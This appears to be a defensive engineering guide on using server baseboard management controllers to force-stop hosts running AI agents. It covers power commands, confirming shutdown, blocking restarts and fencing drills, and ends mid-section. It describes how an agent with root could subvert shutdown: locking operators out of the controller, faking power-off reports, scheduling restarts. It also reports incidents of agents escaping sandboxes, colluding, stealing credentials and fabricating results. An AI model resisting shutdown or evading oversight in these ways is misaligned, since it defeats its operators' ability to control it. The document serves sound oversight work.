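# Baseboard management controllers as an off-switch for hosts running AI agents

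## What a baseboard management controller does and why it can stop an agent

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer on a server's motherboard. Administrators can use it remotely to switch the server on and off, watch its screen, type at its console and install firmware. None of this depends on the server's operating system. Almost every server in a data centre has a BMC. The rest of the server, including the main processors, memory and operating system, is called the host.

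Manufacturers fitted controllers to save administrators a trip to the machine room. The controllers could also help people who run AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to run commands, edit files and call other services. Operators usually place an agent in an environment meant to limit what it can reach, and they want a way to stop it that still works if that environment fails. The controller is an obvious candidate because it can cut the host's main power regardless of what the host's software is doing.

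Another advantage of baseboard management controllers is that AI servers already have them. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* names the DGX H100, one of the company's AI systems, among the machines that rely on them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building off-switches into AI chips, but notes that hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and that new chips take even longer to replace old ones.

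### A second computer on standby power

The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) describes the controller as an embedded component that runs independently of the server's operating system and keeps its capabilities even after the server shuts down. Much of that independence comes from separate hardware and software. According to *Lights Out*, HD Moore's slides for an August 2026 conference talk, the controller has its own processor, memory, flash storage and operating system, as well as user accounts separate from the host's. The operating system is often a version of Linux, though HPE's controllers run a commercial system called INTEGRITY.

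The controller also gets its power separately from the host. A server's power supplies produce main power, which feeds the processors and memory only while the machine is on, and a small standby output called auxiliary power, which is available whenever the server is plugged into a live outlet. The controller runs on auxiliary power, so when a technician plugs in a new server, the controller boots and starts accepting connections before anyone turns the host on. It keeps running after the host shuts down, and according to Moore, only a loss of mains power turns it off.

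An operator can order the controller to power off the host at any time, even before the operating system has loaded or after it has crashed, and can then query the controller to see whether the host went down. But powering off the host does not affect the controller, so any tampering with the controller's firmware or accounts will still be there when the host comes back.

A login to the controller gives access to more than the power button. Moore lists the keyboard, screen, mouse, serial console, firmware updates and the choice of what the host boots from. Anyone who has an administrator's password for stopping the agent can therefore also take over the host, which is a reason to guard the password more closely than one that could only turn the host off.

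Operators normally reach the controller out-of-band, meaning over a network and without using the host's operating system. The controller may have its own network port or share one with the host; Kerner notes in *Out of band, out of mind* that many servers ship with a single shared port. Operators can also reach the controller in-band, through software on the host that sends it commands over connections on the motherboard. An off-switch should use the out-of-band route, because the in-band route depends on software that the operator may no longer trust.

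Not every operator has an out-of-band route. Some rent bare-metal servers (whole physical machines) from a cloud company, which may run the management network for many customers at once, according to Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers*. These operators should find out in advance whether the company offers a forced power-off, who may order it, and how long it takes.

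### Standards and product names

The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) dates from the 1990s and is still the most common protocol for reaching a controller. It defines commands for functions such as power, sensors and accounts. The commands can travel over a network or come from the host, usually through an in-band channel called Keyboard Controller Style (KCS). *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, a 2013 alert hosted by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that IPMI gives low-level access that can override an operating system's controls, which is also what an off-switch needs.

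Redfish, published by the industry body DMTF, is the newer standard. It works through web requests, so operators can script it with ordinary web tools. Many controllers support both standards.

HPE calls its controller iLO, for Integrated Lights-Out, and Dell calls its controller iDRAC, for Integrated Dell Remote Access Controller. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 conference paper, found that the big vendors' products offer much the same capabilities. Other names refer to firmware that several manufacturers share. MegaRAC comes from American Megatrends (AMI), and Eclypsium's *BMC&C* reports that it is in millions of devices from several leading manufacturers. OpenBMC is open source, and Moore lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and the largest cloud operators among those that build on it. A flaw in shared firmware can affect servers from many brands, so an operator needs to know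 which firmware a server runs as well as its brand.

### Why the power-off works without the host's software

An operator can try to stop an agent from inside the operating system by ending its process or shutting down the machine. To end the process, the operator sends a command, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, carries it out. In a shutdown, the operating system closes its services one by one, finishes writing to disk and then signals the hardware to drop the power. All of these steps depend on software running on the host. An agent with an ordinary user account can do little to interfere with them, but an agent with host root, meaning full administrative control of the host's operating system, can alter the shutdown procedure, replace the programs the operator relies on or arrange its own restart. Even if the agent isn't trying to resist, a supervisor program that restarts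 crashed jobs will bring it back.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a mild version of the problem from the laboratory. On several occasions, the agent modified its own code after failing to break into a machine or copy itself. The researchers had already decided that no protection inside the agent's virtual machine could count as a security boundary, because the agent controlled everything in there. They put their controls on the host that ran the virtual machines, in what they call a privilege domain that the agent cannot reach. The same reasoning supports using a baseboard management controller. If the agent might one day take over the host too, the means of stopping it has to sit outside the host's operating system.

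A forced power-off does sit outside it. The operator logs in to the controller over the network and sends the command. The controller's firmware changes a signal on the motherboard, the power circuitry drops the main supply, and the processors stop wherever they are. The host's operating system takes no part in this and the agent gets no warning. (Controllers also offer a gentler shutdown, but that one is a request to the operating system and has the same weakness as a command typed on the host.)

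A forced power-off ends every other job on the host, may corrupt files that were being written to disk, and destroys any evidence of the agent's activity that was in memory. It also stops only that host. If the agent's model runs on a different server from its tools, cutting power to the machine with the tools leaves the model running. Any programs the agent has started on other machines also keep running.

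### The connection back to the host

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on that year's agent incidents, states that kill mechanisms must use identities and infrastructure that the agent cannot reach. The controller's separate processor and accounts meet much of this requirement, but its location is a problem because it sits on the same board as the host. Manufacturers deliberately connected the two so that software on the host could read sensors, set the controller's network address and update its firmware.

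Moore describes five such connections. Three of them let the host act on the controller, and he reports that neither end authenticates the other. Using them requires root on the host but no controller password. On some firmware, host root is enough to add a controller account or change an existing account's password. The host can therefore change the controller, even though the controller can operate without the host. Whether the off-switch works depends on how much of this access the agent can exploit.

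### Three levels of access

**At level (a), the agent is confined to a container or a virtual machine.** The power-off should work. A container is a walled-off set of processes that shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. An agent can be root inside either without being root on the host. The in-band connections need host root, so the agent can't use them. But a controller accepts network connections from anywhere that can route to it, so an agent could still try to log in if the operator has left a path open, even from a virtual machine whose isolation is intact. If there is no such path, the controller is a backup at this level, because stopping the container or virtual machine from the host is quicker and doesn't interrupt the host's other jobs.

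At level (b), where the agent has host root, the power-off should still work provided that the agent has not already changed the controller. The host's operating system cannot block a forced power-off that arrives out-of-band. However, an agent with host root and an open in-band connection may be able to lock the operator out first by changing a password. Whether the power-off works therefore depends on whether the operator closed those connections beforehand and on how quickly somebody acts. If an agent has held host root for an unknown time with the connections open, it is prudent to assume that it has reached the controller.

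At **level (c)**, the agent controls the controller or holds its credentials, and the operator can no longer count on the power-off. If the agent has only stolen credentials, the firmware still works and a power-off will probably succeed, but a copy of the agent on another machine could switch the host back on or delete the operator's account. Control of the firmware is worse, because both the command and the confirmation pass through it. The controller could accept the command, leave the host running and report that it is off. Human attackers have already done something similar. iLOBleed, malicious code found in 2021 on HPE's iLO 4, faked a firmware upgrade and stayed in place. The remedy at this level is to cut the electricity upstream of the server, using equipment that does not take commands from the controller.

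Levels (b) and (c) are separate because, as InfoQ (2026) rightly says, control of the management controller is a fundamentally different kind of access from control of an operating system, even though one can lead to the other. An operator can deal with an agent at level (b) by powering off the host and reinstalling it, but the same steps may have no effect on an agent at level (c).

### Whether agents get that far

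Neither level can be treated as hypothetical any longer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In a technical report that August, OpenAI said that agents gained root on the virtual machine around a test sandbox, on a worker node in its research infrastructure and on at least one production node at Hugging Face. The worker node belonged to a managed cloud service and may itself have been a virtual machine, so this is not a clear case of level (b), but it is close enough to plan for. OpenAI now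 designs its research clusters on the assumption that a compute node may be compromised.

Two details in OpenAI's timeline matter for an off-switch. First, on July 19 the agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some that belonged to the company's security monitoring tool. If operators keep controller passwords in a similar store, an agent could reach level (c) without physical access to a motherboard. Second, the agents had root on the worker node for more than an hour and a half before anyone started to stop them. The first alert that day came at 12:03 UTC, the agents had root by 15:59, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37.

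The case was extreme but not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents. Some agents escaped from a test environment, while others fabricated results or did things their users had not wanted.

As of October 2026, no known public report describes an AI agent attacking a baseboard management controller, and OpenAI's account of the July events does not mention such an attack. The closest case is research directed by people, in which Moore used several AI models to search the firmware of 40 vendors for weaknesses. The models used 38 billion tokens (the units of text they process) in a month, and the project produced 123 confirmed findings and 396 write-ups of failed experiments. People chose the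 targets, rated the severity of the flaws and had physical servers on hand for testing, so the project provides little evidence of what an agent could do alone from inside a host. The results suggest, however, that controller firmware is no longer too obscure for AI models to work on.

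## Powering off the host and keeping it off

To stop an agent through the controller, the operator has to send a power-off command that the host cannot block, check that it worked, and then prevent anything else from turning the host back on. Most of this is routine server administration, but some common practices, such as sending a shutdown request to the operating system or restarting a hung machine, are wrong for a host that an agent may control.

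### Choosing the command

In Redfish, the operator sends the controller a web request for an action called ComputerSystem.Reset. The name is misleading, because the action covers every change of power state, and a parameter called ResetType selects the change. DMTF defines fifteen reset types, of which three matter most here:

- GracefulShutdown lets the operating system shut down safely before the power goes off.
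- ForceOff starts turning the host off immediately.
- PowerCycle turns the host off and then on again.

PowerCycle is the wrong choice for stopping an agent because it ends with the host running, even if the host was already off. If one operator sends ForceOff and a colleague who doesn't know this sends PowerCycle a minute later, the host starts again. FullPowerCycle has the same problem. It imitates unplugging the whole server and plugging it back in, and may restart the controller too.

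IPMI has a similar set of chassis control commands, which operators usually send with the free program ipmitool. NVIDIA's *Power Management* gives examples for one of the company's systems, both from a remote machine and from a session on the controller. Manufacturers have their own names for the same operations. For Dell servers, DTU Physics' *Dell iDRAC*, a university department's administration notes, reproduces the controller's command-line menu. For HPE servers, HPE's *Performing actions* lists the reset types that iLO accepts and a separate action that imitates the power button.

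| Purpose | Redfish | ipmitool | HPE iLO | Dell iDRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the operating system to shut down | GracefulShutdown | chassis power soft | GracefulShutdown, or button action Press | graceshutdown |
| Force the host off | ForceOff | chassis power off | ForceOff, or button action PressAndHold | powerdown |
| Turn off, then on | PowerCycle | chassis power cycle | Not in HPE's list; ForceRestart is the nearest | powercycle |
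| Read the power state | PowerState | chassis power status | PowerState | powerstatus |

Manufacturers support different reset types. Lenovo's *POST*, a guide to the company's reset request, lists PowerCycle but not PushPowerButton, which HPE accepts. DMTF recommends that each controller publish the values it supports, so an operator can check them before writing the script. The script should always state the reset type, because *ComputerSystem.v1_28_0*, DMTF's current definition of a server in Redfish, allows a controller to accept a request without one and carry out the manufacturer's default.

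Operators should also send the power-off command from a machine that runs no agent workloads. Red Hat's *Remote management with IPMI and Redfish by using the rhel_mgmt collection* explains how to automate power commands with Ansible, a widely used administration tool. The administrator starts the job on one machine, and a second machine, the "managed node", contacts the controller of the server whose power will change. The managed node needs a network route to the controller and the controller's password, so if the agent can get into that node, it may reach level (c) without attacking the controller.

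### Why a graceful request is not enough

A graceful shutdown sends a signal to the operating system and works only if the operating system acts on it. HPE says the outcome on iLO 7 depends on the operating system, and recommends using the operating system's own commands instead. In a training video on iDRAC, Dell warns that if the host can't shut down gracefully, nothing happens and no forced shutdown follows. A short press of the physical power button has the same limitation, since Oracle's *Controlling System Power* notes that some operating systems may ignore it.

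Those warnings concern servers with ordinary faults. At level (b), where the agent can tamper with the shutdown procedure, a graceful shutdown request gives no assurance that the host will power off. The agent also learns from the request that somebody wants the host off, which may do harm if the agent can still reach the controller from the host.

A graceful shutdown request is easier to justify at level (a), because the host's operating system is still trustworthy and other people's jobs may be in the middle of writing data. The operator should still set a time limit and send ForceOff when it expires.

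### From the request to the loss of power

A Redfish or IPMI service on the controller receives the request, checks whether the account may change the power state, and passes the command to a power-control program. In OpenBMC's public code for Intel-based servers, the signals this program uses include an output called POWER_OUT. On a typical board, this output acts on the same circuit as the front-panel power button.

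A short pulse on the power-button line acts like a press, and a long pulse acts like holding the button down. For servers that follow the Advanced Configuration and Power Interface (ACPI), DMTF defines the PushPowerButton reset type as a press and ForceOff as an "override", commonly known as a four-second hold. ACPI is the usual standard for power management between hardware and operating systems. Oracle tells technicians to hold the button on its servers for at least five seconds.

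ForceOff works against an agent with host root because it acts as a long hold of the power button, not a short press. The chipset, a set of support circuits for the main processors, responds to a short press by notifying the operating system. If the signal lasts about four seconds, the chipset puts the machine into the S5 ("soft off") state without waiting for software. Logic on the board then turns off the power supplies' main output. The processors and memory lose power, and only the standby output stays on.

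The controller reads other signals to determine what happened. PS_PWROK indicates whether the power supplies' main output is good, and SIO_S5 relates to the soft-off state. OpenBMC's *X86 power control* sets two design goals for this stage. The controller should keep its own record of the host's state, and it should either deliver the result the operator requested or log an error. An operator whose power-off fails should therefore check the controller's log before resending the command.

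A technician can also use the physical power button, but it bypasses the controller only on some boards. The documentation for OpenBMC's power-control program describes a hardware pass-through that lets the button work directly most of the time, partly so that a failed controller doesn't make the server unusable. On other boards, the controller's software handles the press. Chen (2021), in *press the power button for a long time that can't force turn off system power*, told the OpenBMC mailing list about a server that stayed on after a long press. Chen could still hear the power supply's fan, and the processor's heatsink was hot. After five minutes, the controller logged that its graceful power-off timer had finished and put the host back in its "On" state. It had apparently treated the long press as a request for a graceful shutdown. Operators who intend to rely on the button should test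 it on each server model.

### How long each method takes

*Improve graceful power state handling* (Bills, 2021) had recently raised the graceful timer in Chen's log from one minute to five because some operating systems needed more time. It also fixed a more serious problem. The older code ignored all further power commands while the timer ran, so an operator who sent a graceful request and then changed their mind could not force the host off until the timer finished. With the longer timer, that could have taken up to five minutes. The newer code accepts forced commands during the wait, and Bills tested that it did.

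These figures allow a comparison between an operator who sends an uncooperative host a graceful shutdown request and waits for the timer, and one who forces the power off immediately.

| Time since the request | Graceful request, then forced | Forced immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The operating system receives the signal, and so may the agent | The controller begins the equivalent of a long press |
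| About 4 seconds | The host is still running | The chipset starts to turn the host off |
| 1 minute | On the older firmware, the timer ends and the controller accepts forced commands again | The operator is checking that the host is off |
| 5 minutes | On the newer firmware, the timer ends with the host still on | The host has been off for almost five minutes |
| About 5 minutes 4 seconds | On the newer firmware, the host turns off, provided the operator sent ForceOff the moment the timer ended | No change |

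The real times will be a little longer, because logging in and shutting down the power circuits also take time. DMTF includes a temporary "PoweringOff" state for the circuit shutdown. Other manufacturers' timers may differ from OpenBMC's, but almost all of the delay comes from waiting for the host to shut itself down.

An agent that has just received a shutdown signal may use the five minutes differently from one that doesn't know anyone is watching, so the wait may matter even though it is short compared with the hour and a half for which OpenAI's agents had root on a worker node in July before responders began to stop them. With the newer firmware, an operator can cut the wait to, say, 30 seconds and then send ForceOff. With the older firmware, the only way to avoid the wait is to skip the graceful request. Operators need to know before an emergency which version a server has.

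### What stays on

A host can be "Off" under DMTF's definition while some of its components still have auxiliary power. The controller is always one of them, and Moore notes that vendor documentation describes using it to read the host processor's registers while the host is off. Network cards may also keep enough power to detect a wake-up signal or carry the controller's traffic on a shared port.

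Some network cards are more of a concern because they are computers themselves. A data processing unit (DPU), sometimes called a SmartNIC, has its own processors, memory and operating system, and takes over networking or storage work from the host. DMTF treats a DPU as a separate computer system from the server that contains it. HPE's iLO 7 reports whether a SmartNIC's operating system is running, halting or halted. A DPU may stay on after the host is turned off, depending on how the server powers it.

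Even a signal to the DPU may only be a request. *power* (Mnebhi, 2024), a Linux kernel change for NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs, makes a signal on one of the card's pins trigger a graceful shutdown, which the DPU's own operating system has to carry out. If an agent gained root on the DPU as well as the host, the argument against graceful requests would apply to the card too. Operators should find out whether their DPUs keep running when the host is off and, if so, how to cut their power.

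Operators can also turn off the wrong server when several share a chassis. HPE numbers the nodes in its multi-node systems, and turning off one may leave the others running. Before an incident, operators should match each controller's address to a physical machine and, ideally, put the address on a label on the front.

### Confirming that the host is off

A successful reply to a Redfish power-off request means only that the controller accepted the command, and the reply can arrive before the host powers off. A script that checks only the reply will count a graceful shutdown as successful even if the operating system ignores the request.

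The next check is to poll the controller until it reports the host's power state as "Off". This catches most ordinary failures, including the one Chen described. The operator should also check which reset type the command used, because "Off" can also follow Suspend, which, unlike ForceOff, saves the machine's state to disk first. A suspended host can resume where it stopped, with the agent's programs still in progress.

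Neither check is enough if the agent may have compromised the controller, because malicious firmware can fake both. It can also fake the controller's other readings, such as the power consumption in watts that HPE's iLO 7 reports for each main processor. Only evidence that reaches the operator without passing through the controller counts at level (c).

The best independent evidence that a server is off is usually its power draw, measured at the rack's power distribution unit. The reading won't fall to zero, because the controller and other standby components still use some power, so the operator should record in advance what each server draws when busy, idle and off. A server with several power supplies may draw from several outlets, in which case the operator has to add up their readings. The power distribution unit also needs different credentials from the controller, because an agent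 with a password that worked on both could falsify both readings.

The network switch offers a weaker check. When a host turns off, the link on its data port often drops, and the switch records this independently of the controller. But the link can stay up after the host is off if the network card is waiting for a wake-up packet, the controller shares the port or a DPU is still running. The link can also drop while the host is running, because software on the host can disable the port. A technician can listen for fans and feel for heat, as Chen did. Oracle's servers also have an indicator light that blinks in standby, but on many servers the controller operates the lights, so they are poor evidence if the controller is suspect.

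### What can turn the host on again

A powered-off host can turn back on without anyone deciding to restart it, because manufacturers and administrators add automatic restarts to keep services running. Each of these restarts needs to be set differently on a server that hosts an agent.

The **power-restore policy** decides what a server does when mains power returns. DMTF gives three choices: always turn on (HPE calls this PowerOn), always stay off (RemainOff), or return to the last state (Restore). Returning to the last state should keep a host off after a ForceOff, but it will restart a host that was running when someone cut the electricity. "Always stay off" is the better choice for these hosts, although an operator will have to turn each one on by hand after an ordinary power cut. HPE also allows a random delay of up to 120 seconds before an automatic start, so a test that finds a server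 still off a minute after power returns doesn't show that it will stay off.

**Controller restarts.** iLO 7 has a separate option to turn on the server after the controller resets. This option should be off, because operators often reset a misbehaving controller and could turn the host back on by doing so. On Dell servers, a controller reset can also leave the operator unable to reconnect for a few minutes, during which they can't use the controller to power off the host.

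**Wake-on-LAN** lets a network card start the host when it receives a special packet. The common form of this packet needs no password, so a copy of the agent on a nearby machine could send one. Operators should disable the feature in the host's firmware setup as well as in the operating system, because an agent with root on the host could turn the operating system setting back on. They can also block the host's data port at the switch.

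**Clock alarms** start the host at a preset time, using the battery-powered clock on the motherboard. Software on the host can usually set one, so an agent with host root could use one to restart the host after the operator powers it off. The firmware setup often has an option to disable these alarms. Some chipsets ignore alarms and wake-up packets after a forced power-off. Operators should test this by setting an alarm on a spare server of the same model, forcing the server off and seeing whether it starts.

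**Watchdog timers** restart a host that has frozen. Software on the host has to reset the timer regularly, and if it stops, the controller takes a preset action. DMTF's options include doing nothing, resetting the system, cycling the power and powering down. A watchdog set to reset the system could interrupt a stalled graceful shutdown and restart the host, so powering down is the safer setting. Even with that setting, the watchdog is not a reliable dead man's switch, because an agent with root on the host can keep resetting the timer.

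**Provisioning software** can turn the host back on, and it is easy to forget because it runs on another machine. One of Red Hat's sample Ansible tasks is called "Ensure a machine is powered on", and if it runs on a schedule, it will undo the power-off at its next run. Red Hat's *Using Power Management Features on Managed Hosts* describes an older version of Satellite, a server management product, that stores controller credentials and sends power commands to the servers it manages. Cluster software may also restart failed machines, including those it forced off through fencing. The operator should put the host into maintenance mode in every such tool before turning the host off. If there are too many tools to check, changing the controller's password will lock out every tool that logs in with it.

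Several of these settings are stored in the controller, and an agent with root on the host may have been able to change them. After the power-off, the operator should read the settings again and compare them with a saved copy. iLO 7 also keeps a lifetime count of the minutes the server has been on. If the operator notes the count after the power-off and it is higher the next morning, the host has been running.

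The operator can also make an accidental restart less harmful by using Redfish to override the host's normal boot device, either once or until someone cancels the override. On iLO 7, the override can send the host to the firmware setup menu. If a tool or a colleague then turns on the host, it should stop at that menu without loading the operating system the agent was running in. This protects against most of the accidents above, but not against someone who can log in to the controller and remove the override.

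### Whether to cut the network first

Turning off the host's power stops the programs running on it. Cutting its network connection prevents the agent from sending data out or starting new work on other machines, but programs on the host keep running. If the agent's model runs on a different server, cutting the network also separates the model from its tools on this host, although scripts it has already started will continue.

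The main argument for cutting the network before the power is that it preserves evidence. Memory can hold running programs that no longer exist on disk, open connections, encryption keys and, if the model runs on the host, the text it was working from. Cutting the power erases all of this. At level (a), the operator can disconnect a virtual machine, pause it from the host and save its memory before shutting anything down. The agent doesn't control the software that makes the copy, so the copy should be reliable.

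At level (b) that is no longer true. Redfish's Nmi reset type sends the host a diagnostic interrupt, and many operating systems can respond by saving the contents of memory before they halt. But an agent with host root can change that response. Waiting for evidence also gives the agent time to delete files or try to change the controller from inside the host, and a sudden loss of network may alert it. Here it is better to block the data ports and send ForceOff within seconds of each other, and accept the loss of memory contents. Logs already sent to another machine will survive, as will data already written to disk. Investigators should copy the disks without starting the host's own operating system.

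If the controller and the host share a physical network port, shutting that port at the switch also cuts off the operator's route to the controller. The operator must therefore reverse the usual order, forcing the power off and confirming it before disconnecting the port. If the switch can block the host's traffic while letting the controller's through, a rule that does so avoids this problem, but the operator should set it up and test it in advance. At level (c), the operator should also disconnect the controller, so that a copy of the agent elsewhere can't log in and turn the host back on. The operator should cut the electricity upstream as well.

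### Jobs and copies on other machines

Turning off one host can cause the agent's work to start somewhere else. Job schedulers treat a forced power-off like a hardware failure, and many rerun the interrupted job on another machine. Virtualisation systems can do the same with a failed host's virtual machines. If it takes only seconds, the operator should cancel the agent's jobs and disable automatic recovery before cutting the power. Otherwise, a second person should do this while the operator forces the host off.

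Copies of the agent that are already running elsewhere must be stopped separately. The agent's access tokens still work after the host goes down, and any cloud machines or scheduled tasks it created with them remain active. Revoking the tokens stops new requests, but programs that are already running may continue without them. In the July incident, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so handling one host at a time would have been much too slow. Operators need a script that can force off a whole group of hosts and a current list of the machines and accounts each agent can use. They should store both somewhere other than those hosts, because once the power is off, records on the hosts' disks will be out of reach until someone has examined the disks.

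## Failures without an attacker, and how to measure them

A power-off command works only if the controller is running, the operator can reach it and the login is valid. Any of these conditions can fail without an attacker. The fault may go unnoticed for months because a server can run normally without a working controller. The operator may discover it only when trying to stop an agent.

### Common faults

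Controllers sometimes hang. Temple University's *Remote Control with IPMI*, a course page on running clusters, describes controllers that are still reachable over the network but no longer carry out commands. A successful ping is therefore poor evidence that the off-switch works. The page recommends restarting the controller with another IPMI command, but that command may fail too because the same controller has to carry it out.

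Heavy monitoring can cause a hang. HPE's *Change Settings for HMS Collector Polling of Air-Cooled Nodes*, from the manual for its Cray supercomputers, describes a service that collects readings every 10 seconds. Some Gigabyte servers have controllers with unstable AMI firmware, and when these are overloaded they can stop responding or return incorrect data. The services that control power and install firmware then can't use them. HPE says this is most likely while nodes are booting or receiving firmware updates. If restarting the controller doesn't help, staff have to unplug the server for 30 seconds, plug it back in and wait at least two minutes. (Unplugging also stops the agent, so on an agent's host the operator could simply leave the cables out.)

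HPE advises keeping this polling off by default and enabling it only when needed, such as while jobs are running. A host that runs an AI agent may always have jobs running. If so, a longer polling interval is the practical choice.

Controllers and other power equipment also limit how many people or programs can connect. According to SUSE's *Fencing and STONITH*, most devices that clusters use to cut power accept only one session at a time, and some can't handle more than about ten connections a minute. Several people may try to log in at once during an incident, so it is safer to have one person or one script send all the commands.

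Passwords can differ across a fleet that contains different kinds of server. One ticket on Pagure, where the Fedora project's administrators track their work, mentions machines that had a different password because they had their own password requirements. A password may also expire, or a replacement motherboard may arrive with the factory login. In each case, an operator who tries the usual password sees the same rejection as if an agent had changed it. Unless there is a record of an innocent cause, the operator should treat a rejected login as a possible attack and cut the power another way.

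Other faults affect many controllers at once. If a management switch fails, the operator can't reach any controller connected through it, while the hosts keep running and can still use the data network. A controller installing new firmware may not carry out commands until it has restarted, so operators should update controllers in small batches, preferably when no agent is running on the hosts.

### Lessons from cluster fencing

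The longest practical record of powering off machines that may not cooperate comes from high-availability clusters, in which servers take over one another's work. If one server, or node, stops responding, the others can't distinguish a crash from a lost connection. If they take over its disks while it is still writing to them, they may corrupt the data. So they first "fence" the node, which means making sure it has stopped, usually by cutting its power.

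Red Hat's *Fencing*, a chapter on the open-source cluster manager Pacemaker, states that no fencing device should depend on its target working properly. This rules out logging in to the node and running a shutdown command, except in tests. The same rule suits a host that an AI agent may control, although an agent, unlike a fault, might try to keep the host on.

Pacemaker cuts power by running a small script for each type of device. (The documentation calls these scripts "fence agents", but they have nothing to do with AI.) In a reply to Hodain's *System is not power on after a fencing operation (ILO3)* (2014), a bug report, the engineer Marek Grac set out the sequence. With the default times that Red Hat lists for the IPMI script, it goes as follows:

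1. The script logs in to the controller and reads the host's power state.
2. It sends the "off" command.
3. It waits two seconds.
4. It keeps reading the power state until the controller reports that the host is off, for up to 20 seconds.
5. If the host is still on, the script reports a failure, and Pacemaker can try again or use another device.

When the cluster starts the operation itself, Pacemaker allows 60 seconds by default for all attempts with one device. If the first attempt hangs for the whole minute, there is no time for a second. The script's own shorter time limits prevent this by ending a stuck attempt early. An operator's power-off script should have similar limits.

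The power check can wrongly show that a server is off or that it is still on. Hodain reported that a server with iLO 3 could appear to be off for a few seconds while it was still running. The cluster software then sent the "on" command too early, and the server stayed down. In *fence_ipmilan*, a message to a Linux cluster mailing list, an administrator described the opposite error on a Supermicro board. The script checked after a fixed two seconds and reported that the power was still on at about the moment the machine went down. An operator's script should keep checking until a deadline, and check again after the first "off" reading.

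Administrators also disable the soft shutdown that the operating system on a cluster node starts when the power button is pressed. Red Hat's *Configuring ACPI for use with integrated fence devices* explains that some controllers fence a node by imitating only a short press, and that the resulting shutdown is slow and may fail if the node freezes partway through. Red Hat prefers setting the host's firmware to "Instant-Off" or its equivalent, so that the button cuts the power without delay. If that isn't possible, administrators can configure Linux to ignore the button.

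The firmware option is better for a host that runs an agent, because an agent with root access on the host could reverse the Linux setting. With the firmware option, however, a graceful shutdown request that imitates a short press may cut the power before other jobs have finished.

### Why clusters want a second device

According to Red Hat, a controller that shares power with its host should not be the host's only fencing device. If that power fails, the host and its controller both become unreachable, and the surviving nodes can't confirm that the host has stopped. SUSE warns that the cluster will keep trying to fence the host indefinitely while all other operations wait.

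This argument applies only partly to stopping an agent. A host without electricity has already stopped, so the operator lacks only confirmation. The danger is that the host may start again when the power returns. A fault in the controller alone is more serious, because the host may keep running while the controller can't receive the command to stop it.

Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* also warns about controllers that share the host's network connection. The warning applies fully to an off-switch, because a network fault can cut the operator off from the controller while programs on the host keep running, including any the agent has started. Pacemaker can be set to try the controller first and, if that fails, the rack's power outlets. Operators who run agents need a similar fallback.

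Two other features of clusters are unsuitable for an agent's host. Pacemaker reboots a fenced node by default, which would bring the agent's host back, so the operator has to change the action to "off". Red Hat notes that any node can normally fence any other, and the cluster's configuration may contain the controllers' passwords. An agent that gained root on one node might therefore reach level (c) on all of them.

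### What operators have measured

There is no known public figure for how often controllers in a large fleet fail to carry out a forced power-off. The available measurements cover related problems, mainly slow responses and controllers that operators can't reach.

*MonSTer* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2020) reports response times from a cluster of 467 Dell servers at Texas Tech University. The monitoring system sent four Redfish requests to every server's controller each minute, over a separate management network. A request took 4.29 seconds on average, and all 1,868 requests took about 55 seconds. The controllers couldn't handle many requests, so the researchers added timeouts and retries to improve the success rate, which they did not publish.

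These were requests for health and sensor readings, and power commands may behave differently, but the figures allow a rough estimate for a mass power-off. One ForceOff command and three status checks also make four requests per host, so at the same speed, stopping and checking a similar fleet would take about a minute. Pausing the monitoring system first would reduce the load on the controllers.

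A very short timeout would cause unnecessary failures. *Redfish timeout monitoring iLO4*, a thread on the forum of the monitoring product Checkmk, includes an error from a request that timed out after three seconds, less than the average response time at Texas Tech. But a long timeout doesn't prevent every failure. In *Call for Redfish beta testers*, on the same forum, a user with a new HPE server and the latest iLO 6 firmware often ran out of retries even with a 30-second limit, although requests worked again five minutes later. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the faults are.

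Some controllers have never worked remotely. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, recorded an attempt to fix this in a December 2016 task titled *Remote IPMI doesn't work for ~17% of the fleet*. Staff enabled remote IPMI on the hosts where it was off and confirmed that it then worked. On some other hosts it was already enabled but still failed, and someone had to check those one by one. The 17% is the share of controllers that didn't work when staff looked. It is a good reason to test every controller at least once, but it doesn't predict how often a previously tested controller will fail.

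Cloudflare's hardware diagnostics include an IPMI connectivity check that a machine must pass before moving on to acceptance tests. Operators could similarly keep agents off a host until its controller has passed a power-off test.

### Running a drill

Operators need two kinds of test. The first is a frequent check that logs in with the emergency credentials and reads the power state. It doesn't interrupt the host, and it detects wrong passwords, failed network switches and many hung controllers. SUSE considers a check every 30 minutes sufficient for most fencing devices. The second test is a full drill in which the operator forces the host off, because a controller that can report the power state may still fail to change it.

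Full drills need not cause much extra downtime. Before taking a host out of service for maintenance, staff can stop its jobs, finish writing to disk and then turn it off using the emergency procedure. The drill should use the same machine, credentials and script as the operator would in an incident. Some drills should take place at night with the staff on call, since finding the right address and password may take longer than the power-off.

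The operator has to define failure before starting the drill. A drill could reasonably count as a failure if the power reading at the rack shows that the host is not off within 60 seconds of the first command. A drill that takes three attempts but meets the deadline would then count as a success. The record should include any retries, along with the server model, the controller's firmware version and the management switch, so that staff can see whether failures have a common cause.

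Red Hat recommends testing in stages: logging in to the device by hand, running the fencing script, running the cluster's own fencing command, and finally simulating a failure. For an agent's host, the last stage could be a simulated alert that requires staff to identify the host, stop its jobs on other machines and force it off. This would test the staff and records as well as the controller.

### How much a run of successes proves

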